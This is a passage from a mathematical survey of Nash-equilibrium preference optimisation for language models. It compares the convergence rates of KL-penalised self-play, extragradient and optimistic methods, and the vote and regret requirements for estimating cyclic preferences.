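With cyclic preferences, a response to the current policy is out of date as soon as the policy changes, so multiplicative weights keeps circling. Pulling each new policy slightly towards the reference policy damps the circling but also changes the policy that the method converges to. Responding to a prediction of the next policy avoids that change, but makes the speed of convergence depend heavily on the preferences.

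### How the KL penalty damps the circling

In the penalised game, each side pays τ times its KL divergence from the reference policy μ. Mirror descent, the general method to which multiplicative weights belongs, then has this update:

π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ) · e^(η · P(y beats π_t)).

The two powers are new. On a logarithmic scale, they move the policy a fraction ητ of the way back to μ in every round. If training starts from μ, repeated use of the formula gives

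log( π_{t+1}(y) / μ(y) ) = η · sum over s ≤ t of (1 − ητ)^(t−s) · P(y beats π_s) + a constant.

Multiplicative weights gives every past round the same weight, so an answer that used to win stays common long after the competing answers have changed. The penalty reduces the weight of older rounds. With η = 0.4 and τ = 0.1, a round's weight halves every 17 rounds.

The update leaves a policy unchanged only if π(y) is proportional to μ(y) · e^(P(y beats π)/τ). A short argument shows that only one policy has this property. Suppose π and π′ both do. Take logarithms of the two formulas, subtract one from the other, multiply by π(y) − π′(y), and add up over all answers. The left side becomes KL(π, π′) + KL(π′, π). The right side becomes 1/τ times

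P(π beats π) − P(π beats π′) − P(π′ beats π) + P(π′ beats π′) = 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0.

Both divergences must therefore be zero, so π and π′ are the same policy, the penalised winner π_τ.

In the running example, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the penalised winner gives A 19.6% of the time, B 36.6% and C 43.8%. Multiplicative weights with a step size of η = 5 spiralled outwards from the uniform policy. Adding the penalty at the same step size brings the policy to 19.5%, 38.8% and 41.7% by round 7, with a KL divergence of 0.001 from the penalised winner.

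The penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. Each round's overshoot is roughly proportional to η², while the penalty's pull back is proportional to ητ, so the pull exceeds the overshoot only if η is small enough compared with τ. In the example, with τ = 0.1, the policy settles near the penalised winner for step sizes up to about 9.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues proved convergence for a variant called Nash-MD. In each round it first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference:

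π_t^μ(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).

It then updates against this mixture:

π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t^μ(y) · e^(η · P(y beats π_t^μ)).

Mirror descent starts from the same mixture but measures win rates against π_t. In Nash-MD the opponent is the mixture too, which leads to a simple bound:

KL(π_τ, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π_τ, π_t) + 2η².

The proof has three steps:

1. Mixing with the reference brings the policy closer to π_τ, apart from a correction: KL(π_τ, π_t^μ) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π_τ, π_t) + ητ · [ KL(π_τ, μ) − KL(π_t^μ, μ) ].
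2. The update against the mixture changes the divergence by at most η · [ 1/2 − P(π_τ beats π_t^μ) ] + 2η².
3. Together, the correction and the bracket in step 2 equal η times one half minus the penalised payoff of π_τ against the mixture. The penalised winner gets at least one half against any policy, so this sum is never positive and can be dropped.

With a constant step size, the bound on the divergence shrinks geometrically but levels off at 2η/τ. To get rid of this floor, Munos and colleagues reduce the step size over time, with η_t = 2 / (τ(t + 2)). This gives

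KL(π_τ, π_T) ≤ 8 / ( τ²(T + 1) ).

For τ = 0.1 and a divergence of 0.01, the bound requires about 80,000 steps, partly because a constant in step 2 is loose. Hoeffding's lemma, which gave the regret bound for multiplicative weights, allows η²/8 there instead of 2η² and reduces the requirement to about 5,000 steps. Neither figure depends on the number of answers, and the developer has to keep only the current policy and the reference.

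### Playing against the current policy

The special opponent turns out to be unnecessary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, use ordinary mirror descent against the current policy. (They call the method INPO, and write η for the inverse of the step size used here.) They prove that

KL(π_τ, π_T) ≤ 32C² / ( τ²(T + 1) ), where C is the larger of Bτ and 1.

The number B limits how far any answer's log probability moves from its value under the reference. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, object that INPO assumes this limit without verifying it. However, the limit follows from the update rule when the updates are exact and start from the reference. The weights on past win rates add up to at most 1/τ, and every win rate lies between 0 and 1, so no log probability can move by more than 1/τ. Hence C = 1, and INPO's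 bound requires four times as many steps as Nash-MD's, about 320,000 for τ = 0.1. The objection does apply to a network that only approximates the updates.

A stronger guarantee for the same update appears in Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), *Magnetic Preference Optimization*. It relies on a theorem that Samuel Sokota and co-authors proved in 2022 for a method they call magnetic mirror descent, in which the reference acts as the magnet. In each round the new policy maximises its win rate against the current one, minus τ times its divergence from the reference and 1/h times its divergence from the current policy. This is INPO's update with a step size of η = h / (1 + hτ). If h is constant and at most τ/L², where L is the largest margin, the theorem gives

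KL(π_τ, π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(π_τ, π₁) / (1 + hτ)^k.

No margin can exceed one half, so with τ = 0.1 the developer can always use h = 0.4, and each step removes about 4% of the remaining divergence. If training starts from the reference, the initial divergence is at most 1/(2τ) = 5, because the penalised winner's margin over μ must be at least as large as its penalty. Reaching a divergence of 0.01 then takes at most about 160 steps, for any number of answers. The other analyses give 80,000 and 320,000 steps, and the difference comes from using a constant step size.

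Convergence can be faster still when cycles are weak. Koriyama and Liang study a version in which the opponent always gives its best penalised response. Its speed depends only on the cyclic part of the preferences, whereas L also includes the part that fits a ranking. In the running example the cyclic part of every margin is 0.2, so with τ = 0.1 their bound guarantees a 20% reduction in the divergence per round, compared with 10% for the magnetic bound, where L = 0.3. If τ is larger than the cyclic part, the policy can jump straight to its best penalised response every round and still converge. To get these rates in general, the developer has to know the size of the cyclic part when choosing the step size.

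### What the penalised winner gives up

All of these methods converge to the penalised winner, which some rival may still beat. The equilibrium condition limits by how much. Against any rival π′, the penalised winner's payoff is at least one half:

P(π_τ beats π′) − τ · KL(π_τ, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ) ≥ 1/2.

Rearranging gives

P(π′ beats π_τ) − 1/2 ≤ τ · KL(π′, μ) − τ · KL(π_τ, μ) ≤ τ · KL(π′, μ).

A rival can therefore gain at most τ times its divergence from the reference. If the reference is uniform over K answers, no divergence exceeds log K, so the exploitability is at most τ log K. In the running example with τ = 0.1, this limit is 0.11. The actual exploitability is 0.022, because a rival that always answers C wins 52.2% of the time. With τ = 0.01, the penalised winner gives the three answers probabilities of 16%, 49% and 35%, which is close to the von Neumann winner, and its exploitability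 falls to about 0.003.

For language models, the usefulness of the bound depends on which rivals matter. A rival that resembles the reference model has a small divergence from it and so gains little. But a rival that always produces one particular 100-token text, each token of which has probability one half under the reference model, has a divergence of 69. With τ = 0.1, the bound on that rival's gain is 6.9, which is uninformative because no gain can exceed 0.5. To limit the gain to 0.01, τ would have to be about 0.00014.

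Such a small penalty makes convergence very slow. In the magnetic bound, each step removes about τ²/L² of the divergence, or roughly one part in 12 million for τ = 0.00014 and L = 1/2. The trade-off appears even with three answers. Suppose a developer wants a final policy with an exploitability of at most 0.01, and allows half of that for the penalty and half for incomplete convergence. The penalty must then be about 0.0046. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between two policies to the square root of half their KL divergence, so the divergence from the penalised winner must be at most 0.00005. The magnetic bound then requires about 120,000 steps, and the original Nash-MD bound requires 7.7 billion. For the mixture of all policies from multiplicative weights, 5,500 rounds were enough.

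### Moving the reference forward

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) avoids the trade-off by solving a series of penalised games with a moderate τ. After each game, the developer replaces the reference with that game's penalised winner. The process can stop only at a policy that is the penalised winner when it is also the reference. The penalty has no effect at that point, so every answer the policy gives must have the same win rate against the policy.

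To see why the stages make progress, write π_n for the reference in stage n and π_{n+1} for the winner of that stage. The winner satisfies

π_{n+1}(y) = π_n(y) · e^(P(y beats π_{n+1})/τ) / Z.

This looks like multiplicative weights with step size 1/τ, except that the win rate is against the next policy rather than the current one. Take logarithms and average over answers drawn from π_{n+1}. This gives KL(π_{n+1}, π_n) = 1/(2τ) − log Z. Averaging over a von Neumann winner π* instead gives

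KL(π*, π_n) − KL(π*, π_{n+1}) = P(π* beats π_{n+1})/τ − log Z ≥ 1/(2τ) − log Z = KL(π_{n+1}, π_n).

The inequality holds because π* wins at least half the time against any policy. Each stage therefore brings the policy closer to π* by at least the divergence between the stage's starting and ending policies. In the running example with τ = 0.1, the first stage reduces the policy's divergence from π* from 0.087 to 0.038, and each later stage roughly halves it.

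Wang and colleagues prove that the stages converge to the original von Neumann winner, but they don't prove how many stages this takes. In practice a developer can't tell exactly when a penalised game is solved, so MPO moves the reference after a fixed number of steps. *COMAL* (2026) also proves last-iterate convergence to an exact von Neumann winner. Developers can wrap its "meta-algorithm" around many existing preference-optimisation methods with few changes.

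### Looking one step ahead

The stages work because each update is computed against the next policy, but finding that policy requires solving a whole game. The extragradient method approximates it with a trial step, which takes little computation. It then measures every answer's win rate against the trial policy and uses those win rates to update from the starting point.

In the running example without a penalty, an ordinary update with η = 5 moves the uniform policy to 27% A, 27% B and 45% C, as before. The extragradient method uses this result only as a trial policy. B's win rate against the trial policy is 49.0%, up from 46.7% against the uniform one, because the trial policy answers C more often and B beats C. A's win rate falls from 46.7% to 41.9%. The method then uses these new win rates to update the uniform policy, which gives 23% A, 32% B and 45% C. Compared with the ordinary update,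 this shifts probability from A to B, to which the von Neumann winner gives half its probability.

| Round | A | B | C | Exploitability | KL(π*, π_t) | KL(π*, π_t), multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.067 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 10% | 43% | 47% | 0.027 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 13% | 61% | 26% | 0.042 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 22% | 45% | 33% | 0.021 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

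The policy still circles, but it moves inwards as it does. Its exploitability rises between rounds 4 and 8 even though the divergence falls throughout, so a developer who tracks only exploitability may think a converging run is getting worse.

Near the winner, with suitably scaled axes, an ordinary update moves the policy at right angles to the line joining it to the winner, so the policy always ends up farther away. At the end of that step, the direction of motion has turned slightly inwards. The extragradient update takes a step in this new direction from the original point, which brings the policy closer to the winner. If the step is a fraction h of the distance to the winner, an ordinary update multiplies that distance by √(1 + h²), and an extragradient update multiplies it by √(1 − h² + h⁴). In the example h is 0.1η, so with η = 5 the distance grows by 12% per round with ordinary updates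 and shrinks by 10% with extragradient updates. Small steps make little progress. With η = 0.04, the extragradient update shrinks the distance by only eight parts in a million per round.

EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, combines the trial step with the KL penalty. With exact win rates they prove that

KL(π_τ, π_T) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T · KL(π_τ, π₀), for η ≤ 1 / (τ + 2K + 1).

For a fixed number of answers, EGPO's step size no longer has to shrink along with the penalty τ. Each step removes a fraction of the remaining error proportional to τ, compared with τ² in the magnetic bound. A developer can therefore choose a tiny penalty and get close to the original winner. If EGPO starts from a uniform reference with τ = D / (4 log K), its final policy has a duality gap of at most D after a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηD), up to logarithmic factors.

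However, the limit on η shrinks as K grows. With τ = 0.001, EGPO's guaranteed speed beats the magnetic bound's only for up to about 124 answers, and if every 100-token text is a possible answer, the permitted step is practically zero. The limit is probably much stricter than necessary, since the run in the table used a step size of 5, while the theorem would allow only 0.14 for three answers.

Optimistic multiplicative weights looks ahead without a trial step. It assumes that each win rate will change by as much in the next round as it did in the last:

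π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t(y) · e^(η · [ 2P(y beats π_t) − P(y beats π_{t−1}) ]).

This method needs one new set of win rates per round, while the extragradient method needs two. When the policy is near the winner and the steps are small, it shrinks the policy's distance from the winner about as fast as ordinary multiplicative weights increases it. ONPO, which Yuheng Zhang and co-authors proposed in 2025, applies the same kind of forecast to language models, but its guarantee covers only the mixture of all policies.

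### The rates side by side

In this table, the tolerance δ is a duality gap when the target is the original von Neumann winner, and a KL divergence when the target is the penalised winner. The step counts omit constants and logarithmic factors. In nested optimisation, each new policy is the solution to a separate minimisation problem, which a developer using a neural network can solve only approximately.

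| Method | Target | Policy that converges | Steps to reach δ | Nested optimisation | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Original | Mixture | 1/δ² | Yes | Exact updates |
| ONPO | Original | Mixture | 1/δ | Yes | Exact updates |
| Nash-MD | Penalised | Last | 1/δ | Yes | Exact updates |
| INPO | Penalised | Last | 1/δ | Yes | Bounded log probability ratios |
| MPO, fixed reference | Penalised | Last | log(1/δ) | Yes | Step size at most τ/L² |
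| MPO, moving reference; COMAL | Original | Last | Converges in the limit | Yes for MPO; depends on the inner method for COMAL | Each game solved accurately enough |
| EGPO | Penalised | Last | log(1/δ) | No | Step size below 1/(2K + 1) |
| EGPO, tiny penalty | Original | Last | 1/δ | No | Also a uniform reference |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Last | log(1/δ), after a burn-in | No | A winner that uses every answer |

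Sources disagree about how fast MPO converges to the original winner. Zhou and colleagues list the rate as unknown, while Chen and colleagues say it takes 1/δ² steps. A fixed reference with a penalty proportional to δ would give the 1/δ² rate, because the magnetic bound then shrinks by a fraction proportional to δ² at each step.

The powers of δ leave out constants that can change which method needs fewer rounds. For three answers and an exploitability of 0.01, EGPO's bound is about 20,000 rounds, several times more than the mixture from multiplicative weights needs. EGPO needs fewer only at finer tolerances. The extra rounds give the developer a single policy rather than thousands.

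Simulations agree with the broad pattern. Zhou and colleagues found that EGPO's error fell geometrically in small games, and its lead over other methods was largest at the weakest penalty they tried, 0.01. Nash-MD with a constant step size levelled off at a higher error, consistent with its bound. Chen and colleagues tested optimistic multiplicative weights on artificial preference matrices with 10 and 100 answers. The penalised methods levelled off at an error that depended on the penalty. The optimistic method kept improving when each answer had its own parameter, and it did better than the others with a small neural network. SPPO, MPO and ONPO did not converge, despite an extensive search over settings. Chen and colleagues suspect that ten gradient steps per inner problem were too few, but these methods already took three to ten times as long to run as the rest.

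### When the logarithmic rate applies

The logarithmic rate is the best in the table, but its assumption is the hardest to meet. Chen and colleagues proved it in December 2025 for preference games with a von Neumann winner that gives every answer positive probability. After a burn-in period, the divergence shrinks each round by a fraction proportional to η²p³, where p is the smallest probability in the winner to which the method converges. An earlier analysis by Chen-Yu Wei and co-authors required the winner to be unique, and its rate shrank exponentially in 1/p. The newer theorem allows several winners, and its rate depends only on powers of p.

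Adding a single bad answer, such as the earlier answer E, which loses to A, B and C, violates the assumption because no von Neumann winner ever gives it. Most texts a language model could write are gibberish that loses to any sensible answer. The assumption also fails when the number of answers is even and the margins have no special pattern. A winner that uses every answer must have a margin of exactly zero against each of them, which no policy can achieve in this case. Chen and colleagues therefore built their test matrices around winners chosen in advance.

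The method can still converge when the assumption fails. E loses to the von Neumann winner 65% of the time, so once the policy is near the winner, E's probability shrinks geometrically and the probabilities of the other three answers change almost as they would without E. The older theorem covers this case because the winner is unique. But neither theorem covers a game with both bad answers and several winners. Language models can easily produce such games, because they write gibberish and can also phrase one good answer in several ways. Other results prove that the method still converges without a unique winner, but they don't establish how fast.

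Even where the theorem applies, its bound on the burn-in can be very large. The bound contains a factor of K²/p⁶, where K is the number of answers and p is at most 1/K, so with 100 answers the factor is at least 10¹⁶. Chen and colleagues believe that neither this bound nor the rate is tight.

The number of options and the range of payoffs are not enough to predict how long optimistic multiplicative weights takes to converge. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) shows that for any sufficiently small d, there is a game with two options per player in which the algorithm's last policies still have a large duality gap after 1/d rounds.

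In their hard game, one player almost always chooses the first option at equilibrium. Early on, that option keeps winning, and the player's record in its favour grows. When the other player adapts, the first player needs many rounds to offset this record, and meanwhile both players overshoot the equilibrium. In one simulation, the probability of the second option fell to about e⁻⁵⁰, and the researchers had to compute with 1,000 digits of precision. Cai and colleagues attribute the delay to the algorithm forgetting the past too slowly. Optimistic gradient descent-ascent, which changes the probabilities directly rather than their logarithms, forgets faster, and its last policy converges at a rate of 1/√T in every game of a given size. But after each step it has to project the result back onto the set of valid probability distributions, which is impractical for a language model. The KL penalty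 also makes an algorithm forget, but it changes the equilibrium the algorithm converges to.

The hard game isn't a preference game, because its two players face different payoffs, but convergence on a three-answer cycle can be slow for a similar reason. In the running example, the speed approaches zero as B's margin over C does. When that margin is 0.1, optimistic multiplicative weights with η = 1.5 removes about 2.3% of the divergence per round near the winner. If the margin shrinks to 0.001, the winner gives A only 0.2% of the time, and each round removes just 0.03%.

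Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) find in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that each round makes vanishingly little progress when a policy gives some option almost no probability. If the equilibrium itself almost excludes an option, the policies must spend many rounds making this slow progress. For games with a single equilibrium that uses every option, Lazarsfeld et al. prove a geometric rate that shrinks exponentially in 1/p, and a lower bound with the same dependence.

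This result is probably compatible with the powers of p in the theorem of Chen and colleagues, although the two appear to conflict, because they measure different things. Chen and colleagues start counting after the burn-in, when the policy is already close to the winner, and consider only preference games. Lazarsfeld and colleagues want one rate that holds from the first round in any two-player zero-sum game of this kind, so that rate must account for the slowest part of the run. The three-answer cycle fits this explanation, because its speed near the winner falls only in proportion to the smallest margin.

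A developer may not need the last policy if an earlier one is good enough. For games with two options per player, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies in a run of T rounds has a duality gap of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the payoffs. In some of these games, every policy in the run is far from the equilibrium in KL divergence. To use this result, the developer would have to measure the duality gap of each candidate. Nobody has yet extended the 1/√T rate to games with more options.

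## How many comparisons each model needs

The convergence rates for self-play assume that the developer knows the exact probability that one answer beats another. In practice, the developer must estimate these probabilities from a limited number of votes. Self-play on the estimates converges to the winner of the estimated preference matrix, which may not be the winner of the true one.

Suppose judges cast 100 votes on each pair in the running example. C has about a 2% chance of getting most of the votes against B, even though B beats C 60% of the time. If that happens, C appears to beat both rivals, so the estimated von Neumann winner always answers C. Its true exploitability is 0.1, and further self-play does not lower it.

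### Updates, comparisons and regret

Papers use the letter T for policy updates, for comparisons and for rounds of learning, so rates that look alike may measure different costs. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, keep updates and comparisons apart. They fit a preference function to n votes and then run T rounds of self-play on the fitted function, with a KL penalty of strength τ. The final policy's duality gap in the penalised game is at most of order

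(1/τ) / √T + (1/τ + 1/τ³) · C · log(N/δ) / n.

Here N is the number of candidate preference functions, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and C is small when the votes cover the pairs that matter. More computation shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. (The first term is pessimistic, since self-play with a constant step size converges geometrically in a penalised game.)

Regret matters when people use the system before training ends. Dividing it by the number of rounds gives an average error. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) distinguishes two versions of regret for the Bradley-Terry model. Average regret compares the best answer's score with the mean score of the two answers shown, and weak regret compares it with the higher of the two. If a learner shows the best answer next to a useless one in every round, its weak regret is zero but its average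 regret keeps growing.

### From scores to arbitrary preferences

A model with more unknowns needs more votes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove a general version of this rule. (They are a different group from the one behind SPPO.) Suppose the true preference function is one of N candidates, and the developer picks the candidate that makes the observed votes most likely. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

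average squared error of the probabilities ≤ 4 · log(N/δ) / n,

where the average is over the same mix of pairs that the judges compared. If each unknown number in a model can take 100 values, it adds log 100, or about 4.6, to log N. The bound therefore grows in proportion to the number of unknowns and falls in proportion to the number of votes. For K answers to one prompt, the models have these numbers of unknowns:

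| Model | Unknowns | With 129 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | K − 1 | 128 |
| Vectors in one plane | 2K − 3 | 255 |
| Vectors in three planes | 6K − 21 | 753 |
| Any preference matrix | K(K − 1)/2 | 8,256 |

If the scores are a linear function of d known features, there are d unknowns, however many answers there are. The bilinear model of Lee and colleagues, which handles cyclic preferences, also has a number of unknowns that depends only on d, because they are the entries of a d × d skew-symmetric matrix. With ten features, linear scores have 10 unknowns and the full matrix has 45. Limiting the matrix to rank 2, which corresponds to a single plane, leaves 17.

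Errors in scores can be much larger than errors in probabilities. An answer that leads by 7 points in a Bradley-Terry model loses about one vote in 1,100, and one that leads by 8 loses about one in 3,000. Telling these leads apart takes thousands of votes. Bounds for the Bradley-Terry model therefore include a constant that grows as the scores spread out.

Matrices that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity have as many free probabilities as any other preference matrix, but the ranking heavily restricts their values. Shah and colleagues proved that, with one vote on every pair, the best possible average squared error is of order 1/K, up to logarithmic factors, the same as for Bradley-Terry. Most of the reduction in error therefore comes from assuming a ranking rather than from the logistic formula. But they knew of no efficient way to reach this rate for every such matrix, and the simple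 method they analysed reaches only 1/√K. With K = 100 answers and constants set to one, the error is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

Without any restriction, each pair needs its own votes, and the average squared error is of order K²/n. For neural networks, the bound based on the number of candidates, N, is too loose to be useful. A preference model with seven billion 16-bit parameters has a log N of about 78 billion, so the bound requires about 3 × 10¹⁵ votes to reduce the typical error to one percentage point. Such models learn from far fewer votes, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

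### Which pairs the votes must cover

These rates measure the error on the kinds of pairs that judges compared. A policy trained on the estimates may depend on other pairs, so a guarantee for the policy requires an assumption about coverage.

A Bradley-Terry model needs only enough comparisons to link all the answers, directly or through other answers. For example, votes on A against B and on B against C also determine the score difference between A and C. In a one-plane vector model, a new answer has two unknown numbers. The developer can find them by comparing the new answer with two known answers whose vectors point along different lines. With r planes, the developer needs 2r known answers. An unrestricted matrix requires votes on A against C themselves, because votes on other pairs give no information about that comparison.

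General preferences can force a learner to keep showing an answer that has already lost badly. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be translated into three answers. X always beats Y, X and Z tie, and Y beats Z slightly more than half the time, so Z is not a safe choice. A learner that dropped Y after it lost to X would never detect that Y beats Z. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the learner wouldn't need to compare Y with Z, because Z's tie with X would put Z far above Y.

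When the set of votes is fixed, Zhang and colleagues require it to cover comparisons between every possible answer and the penalised winner's answers. Qiwen Cui and Simon Du showed in 2022 that learning a zero-sum game from fixed data needs a condition of this kind. This condition is weaker than covering every pair. If a prompt has a thousand bad answers, the half a million pairs among them hardly matter, but each bad answer needs comparisons with the good ones.

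### Choosing pairs while learning

A learner that chooses its own pairs can concentrate on the useful ones. Most dueling bandit algorithms assume that a Condorcet winner exists or that every answer has an underlying utility, as *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) points out, and a cycle can break both assumptions. Aadirupa Saha and Pierre Gaillard's Versatile-DB, published in 2022, does not need them. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) quotes its guarantee, an expected regret of at most

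4√(KT) + 1

after T comparisons among K answers, for any sequence of preference matrices. The benchmark is the single rival answer that would have done best against the answers shown. Average regret therefore limits how far any one answer can beat the mixture of everything the learner has shown, on average over runs. For three answers and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound takes 480,000 comparisons. Multiplicative weights with exact probabilities needed about 5,500 rounds for the same tolerance.

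If one answer beats all the others, the same algorithm has a second bound that grows only with log T, but its constants are large. With ten answers, where the best beats each of the others by a margin of 0.1, the second bound is smaller than the first only after about 4.4 million comparisons.

Measured by regret, the Borda winner is harder to learn than the von Neumann winner. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* proves a lower bound on regret, which is of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) when there is a single prompt and one decision per round. An answer's Borda score depends on its record against all the others, including bad ones, so the learner has to keep showing bad answers to measure it.

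Versatile-DB's guarantee still holds when preferences change because its regret counts wins. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures regret in utility instead. It proves that no algorithm can in general make average regret go to zero if utilities may change arbitrarily and judges rank options by their current utilities. For example, if A is better by 0.1 in 80% of rounds and B is better by 1 in the other 20%, B has the higher total utility, but judges rank A first in most rounds. The rankings would be the same if A were better by 1 and B by 0.1, so an algorithm that sees only rankings can't tell which option has the higher total utility.

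When there are many prompts, a learner needs policies that choose an answer for each one. Dudík and colleagues introduced the von Neumann winner for this setting in 2015. Their strongest algorithm has regret of order √(KT log N), where N is now the number of candidate policies, but its running time and memory grow in proportion to N. They also gave algorithms that avoid this growth if the learner can solve classification problems over the policies efficiently.

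In 2024 Chenlu Ye and co-authors studied a general preference function with a KL penalty, the setting of Nash learning for language models. According to Wu and colleagues, Ye's result implies regret of order √T, or about 1/ε² comparisons for an error of ε. The method draws the second answer from a policy chosen to make the comparison as uncertain as possible, which is hard to implement for a large model.

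In October 2025 Wu and colleagues proved that this exploration isn't necessary for a better rate. Their greedy sampling repeats four steps:

1. Draw one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Collect a vote.
3. Refit the preference function to all the votes so far.
4. Make its penalised winner the new policy.

The regret after T comparisons is of order log T. With all constants set to one, the average regret per comparison at T = 10,000 is about 0.001, compared with 0.01 if the regret were of order √T. In simulations with six answers and τ = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods that explore deliberately.

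The method works because the KL penalty already makes every policy explore. A penalised winner's probability for any answer is within a factor of e^(1/τ) of the reference's, so every answer the reference can give keeps some probability. But the same factor, which is 2.7 for τ = 1 and about 22,000 for τ = 0.1, also multiplies the regret bound. With τ = 0.1 and all other constants set to one, the logarithmic bound falls below √T only after about 340 billion comparisons.

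The regret also includes only the current policy's shortfall, not that of the reference policy, which supplies the second answer in every round. If users saw both answers and both counted toward the regret, it would generally grow in proportion to T.

### Why the penalty gives a faster rate

Without a penalty, the estimated von Neumann winner has an exploitability of at most e if every estimated probability is within e of its true value. Under the estimates, no rival beats this policy more than half the time, so no rival's true win rate against it exceeds 1/2 + e. Since e shrinks like 1/√n with n votes, reaching an exploitability of ε takes about 1/ε² votes.

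With a penalty, the loss is proportional to e², so about 1/ε votes are enough. Lee and colleagues prove this for bilinear preferences and any strongly convex penalty (one whose curvature never falls below a fixed positive level), such as KL divergence.

The argument is easiest to follow for a preference matrix with a KL penalty. Let π̂ be the penalised winner of the estimated matrix, and let π̃ be its strongest rival in the true penalised game. Let X be the amount by which π̃'s penalised payoff exceeds one half, and let D be the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. Let e now be the largest error in any answer's estimated win rate against π̂.

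1. On the estimates, π̃ gets a payoff of at most one half against π̂. The penalties are the same in both games, so X is at most the error in π̃'s estimated win rate.
2. Because margins are skew-symmetric, π̂ wins exactly half the time against itself in both matrices, and the error there is zero. The rival can profit from errors only to the extent that it differs from π̂, so X ≤ e · D.
3. In the true game the rival could copy π̂ and get one half. Since π̃ is the best penalised reply, and the penalty makes payoffs fall off at least quadratically around that reply, X ≥ τD²/2.
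4. Step 3 gives D ≤ √(2X/τ). Putting this into step 2 gives X ≤ 2e²/τ.

A rival can therefore exploit the errors only by moving far from π̂, which the penalty discourages. In the running example, suppose the developer knows two of the margins exactly but overestimates B's margin over C, which is 0.1. The reference is uniform and τ = 0.1.

| Estimated margin of B over C | Exploitability without a penalty | Penalised exploitability X |
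|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.0014 |
| 0.125 | 0.012 | 0.0004 |

Halving the error halves the exploitability in the ordinary game but cuts it to about a quarter in the penalised one.

The fast rate applies only to the distance from the penalised winner. In this example, the penalised winner has an ordinary exploitability of 0.022, which more votes can't reduce. Lowering τ brings the penalised winner closer to the von Neumann winner but weakens the bound. The rival's gain is also at most e, whatever the penalty, so 2e²/τ is an improvement only when e is below τ/2. That threshold is 0.05 for τ = 0.1 and 0.0005 for τ = 0.001. A standard error of 0.0005 requires about a million votes on a single pair. Lee and colleagues' theorem also gives only the slow rate as the penalty vanishes.

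### Dimension, rank and coverage

Lee and colleagues turn their error bound into regret bounds by assuming that the developer has an exploration policy whose answers vary in every feature direction. To measure this variation, they take the average squared component of the answers' feature vectors along each direction and call the smallest one C_min. The feature vectors have d dimensions and length at most one, so C_min can't exceed 1/d.

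Their greedy method draws one answer from the current penalised winner and the other from the exploration policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms of the dimension, its regret is at most the smaller of

d⁴ (log T)² / (τ · C_min) and d² · √T · log T / √C_min.

The first bound grows like 1/τ, while Wu and colleagues' bound grows like e^(1/τ). Good coverage removes the exponential factor because the learner no longer relies on the reference policy to produce rare answers. The second bound doesn't depend on the penalty.

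A second method explores for a fixed number of rounds, fits a matrix of rank at most 2r, then keeps the resulting policy. Its regret bound is of order √(rT/τ) / C_min². This bound depends on r instead of explicit powers of d, but the coverage term 1/C_min² is still at least d². With ten features, one plane, τ = 0.1, the best possible coverage, and constants and logarithms set to one, the smallest of these bounds at T = 10,000 is about 32,000. This is more than the number of rounds, so the bounds guarantee nothing until T is much larger.

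Poor coverage can make learning fail for a very long time. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which INPO, which samples from its own current policy, keeps a large duality gap for a number of samples that grows like e^(1/(4τ)). For τ = 0.01, INPO can still have at least a 50% chance of never having come close to the penalised winner after nine billion samples. The earlier guarantee for INPO remains correct because it assumes exact updates. When the updates are estimated from votes, they depend on which answers the policy happens to produce.

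Their own method, ENPO, also draws answers from an opponent policy that it trains to find poorly covered parts of the game. This removes the exponential dependence without fitting a separate preference model. A variant that needs extra optimisation steps has regret of order log T.

### A good policy in every round

Low regret still allows occasional bad rounds. A developer whose users always see the latest policy may want its exploitability to fall steadily, even though each round brings only one vote. In *The Harder Path*, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) prove that a steady fall is harder to achieve when each player sees only its own result.

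The argument uses a game in which each player has two options. The second player's best policy is always to choose each option half the time, but the first player's best policy depends on the sign of a small unknown number ε. When the second player does this, both of the first player's options win equally often, so the results give the first player no information about ε. If the second player's probabilities differ from one half by δ, each round gives an amount of information proportional to (δε)². To find the sign of ε in T rounds, the first player needs T · δ²ε² to reach some constant.

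When δ can stay large, the players can detect an ε of about 1/√T. But if the second player must stay within about ε of equilibrium in every round, δ shrinks with ε. The condition becomes T · ε⁴ ≈ 1, and the error can't fall faster than T^(−1/4). If the guarantee only has to hold on average over runs, rare exploratory rounds improve this rate to T^(−1/3).

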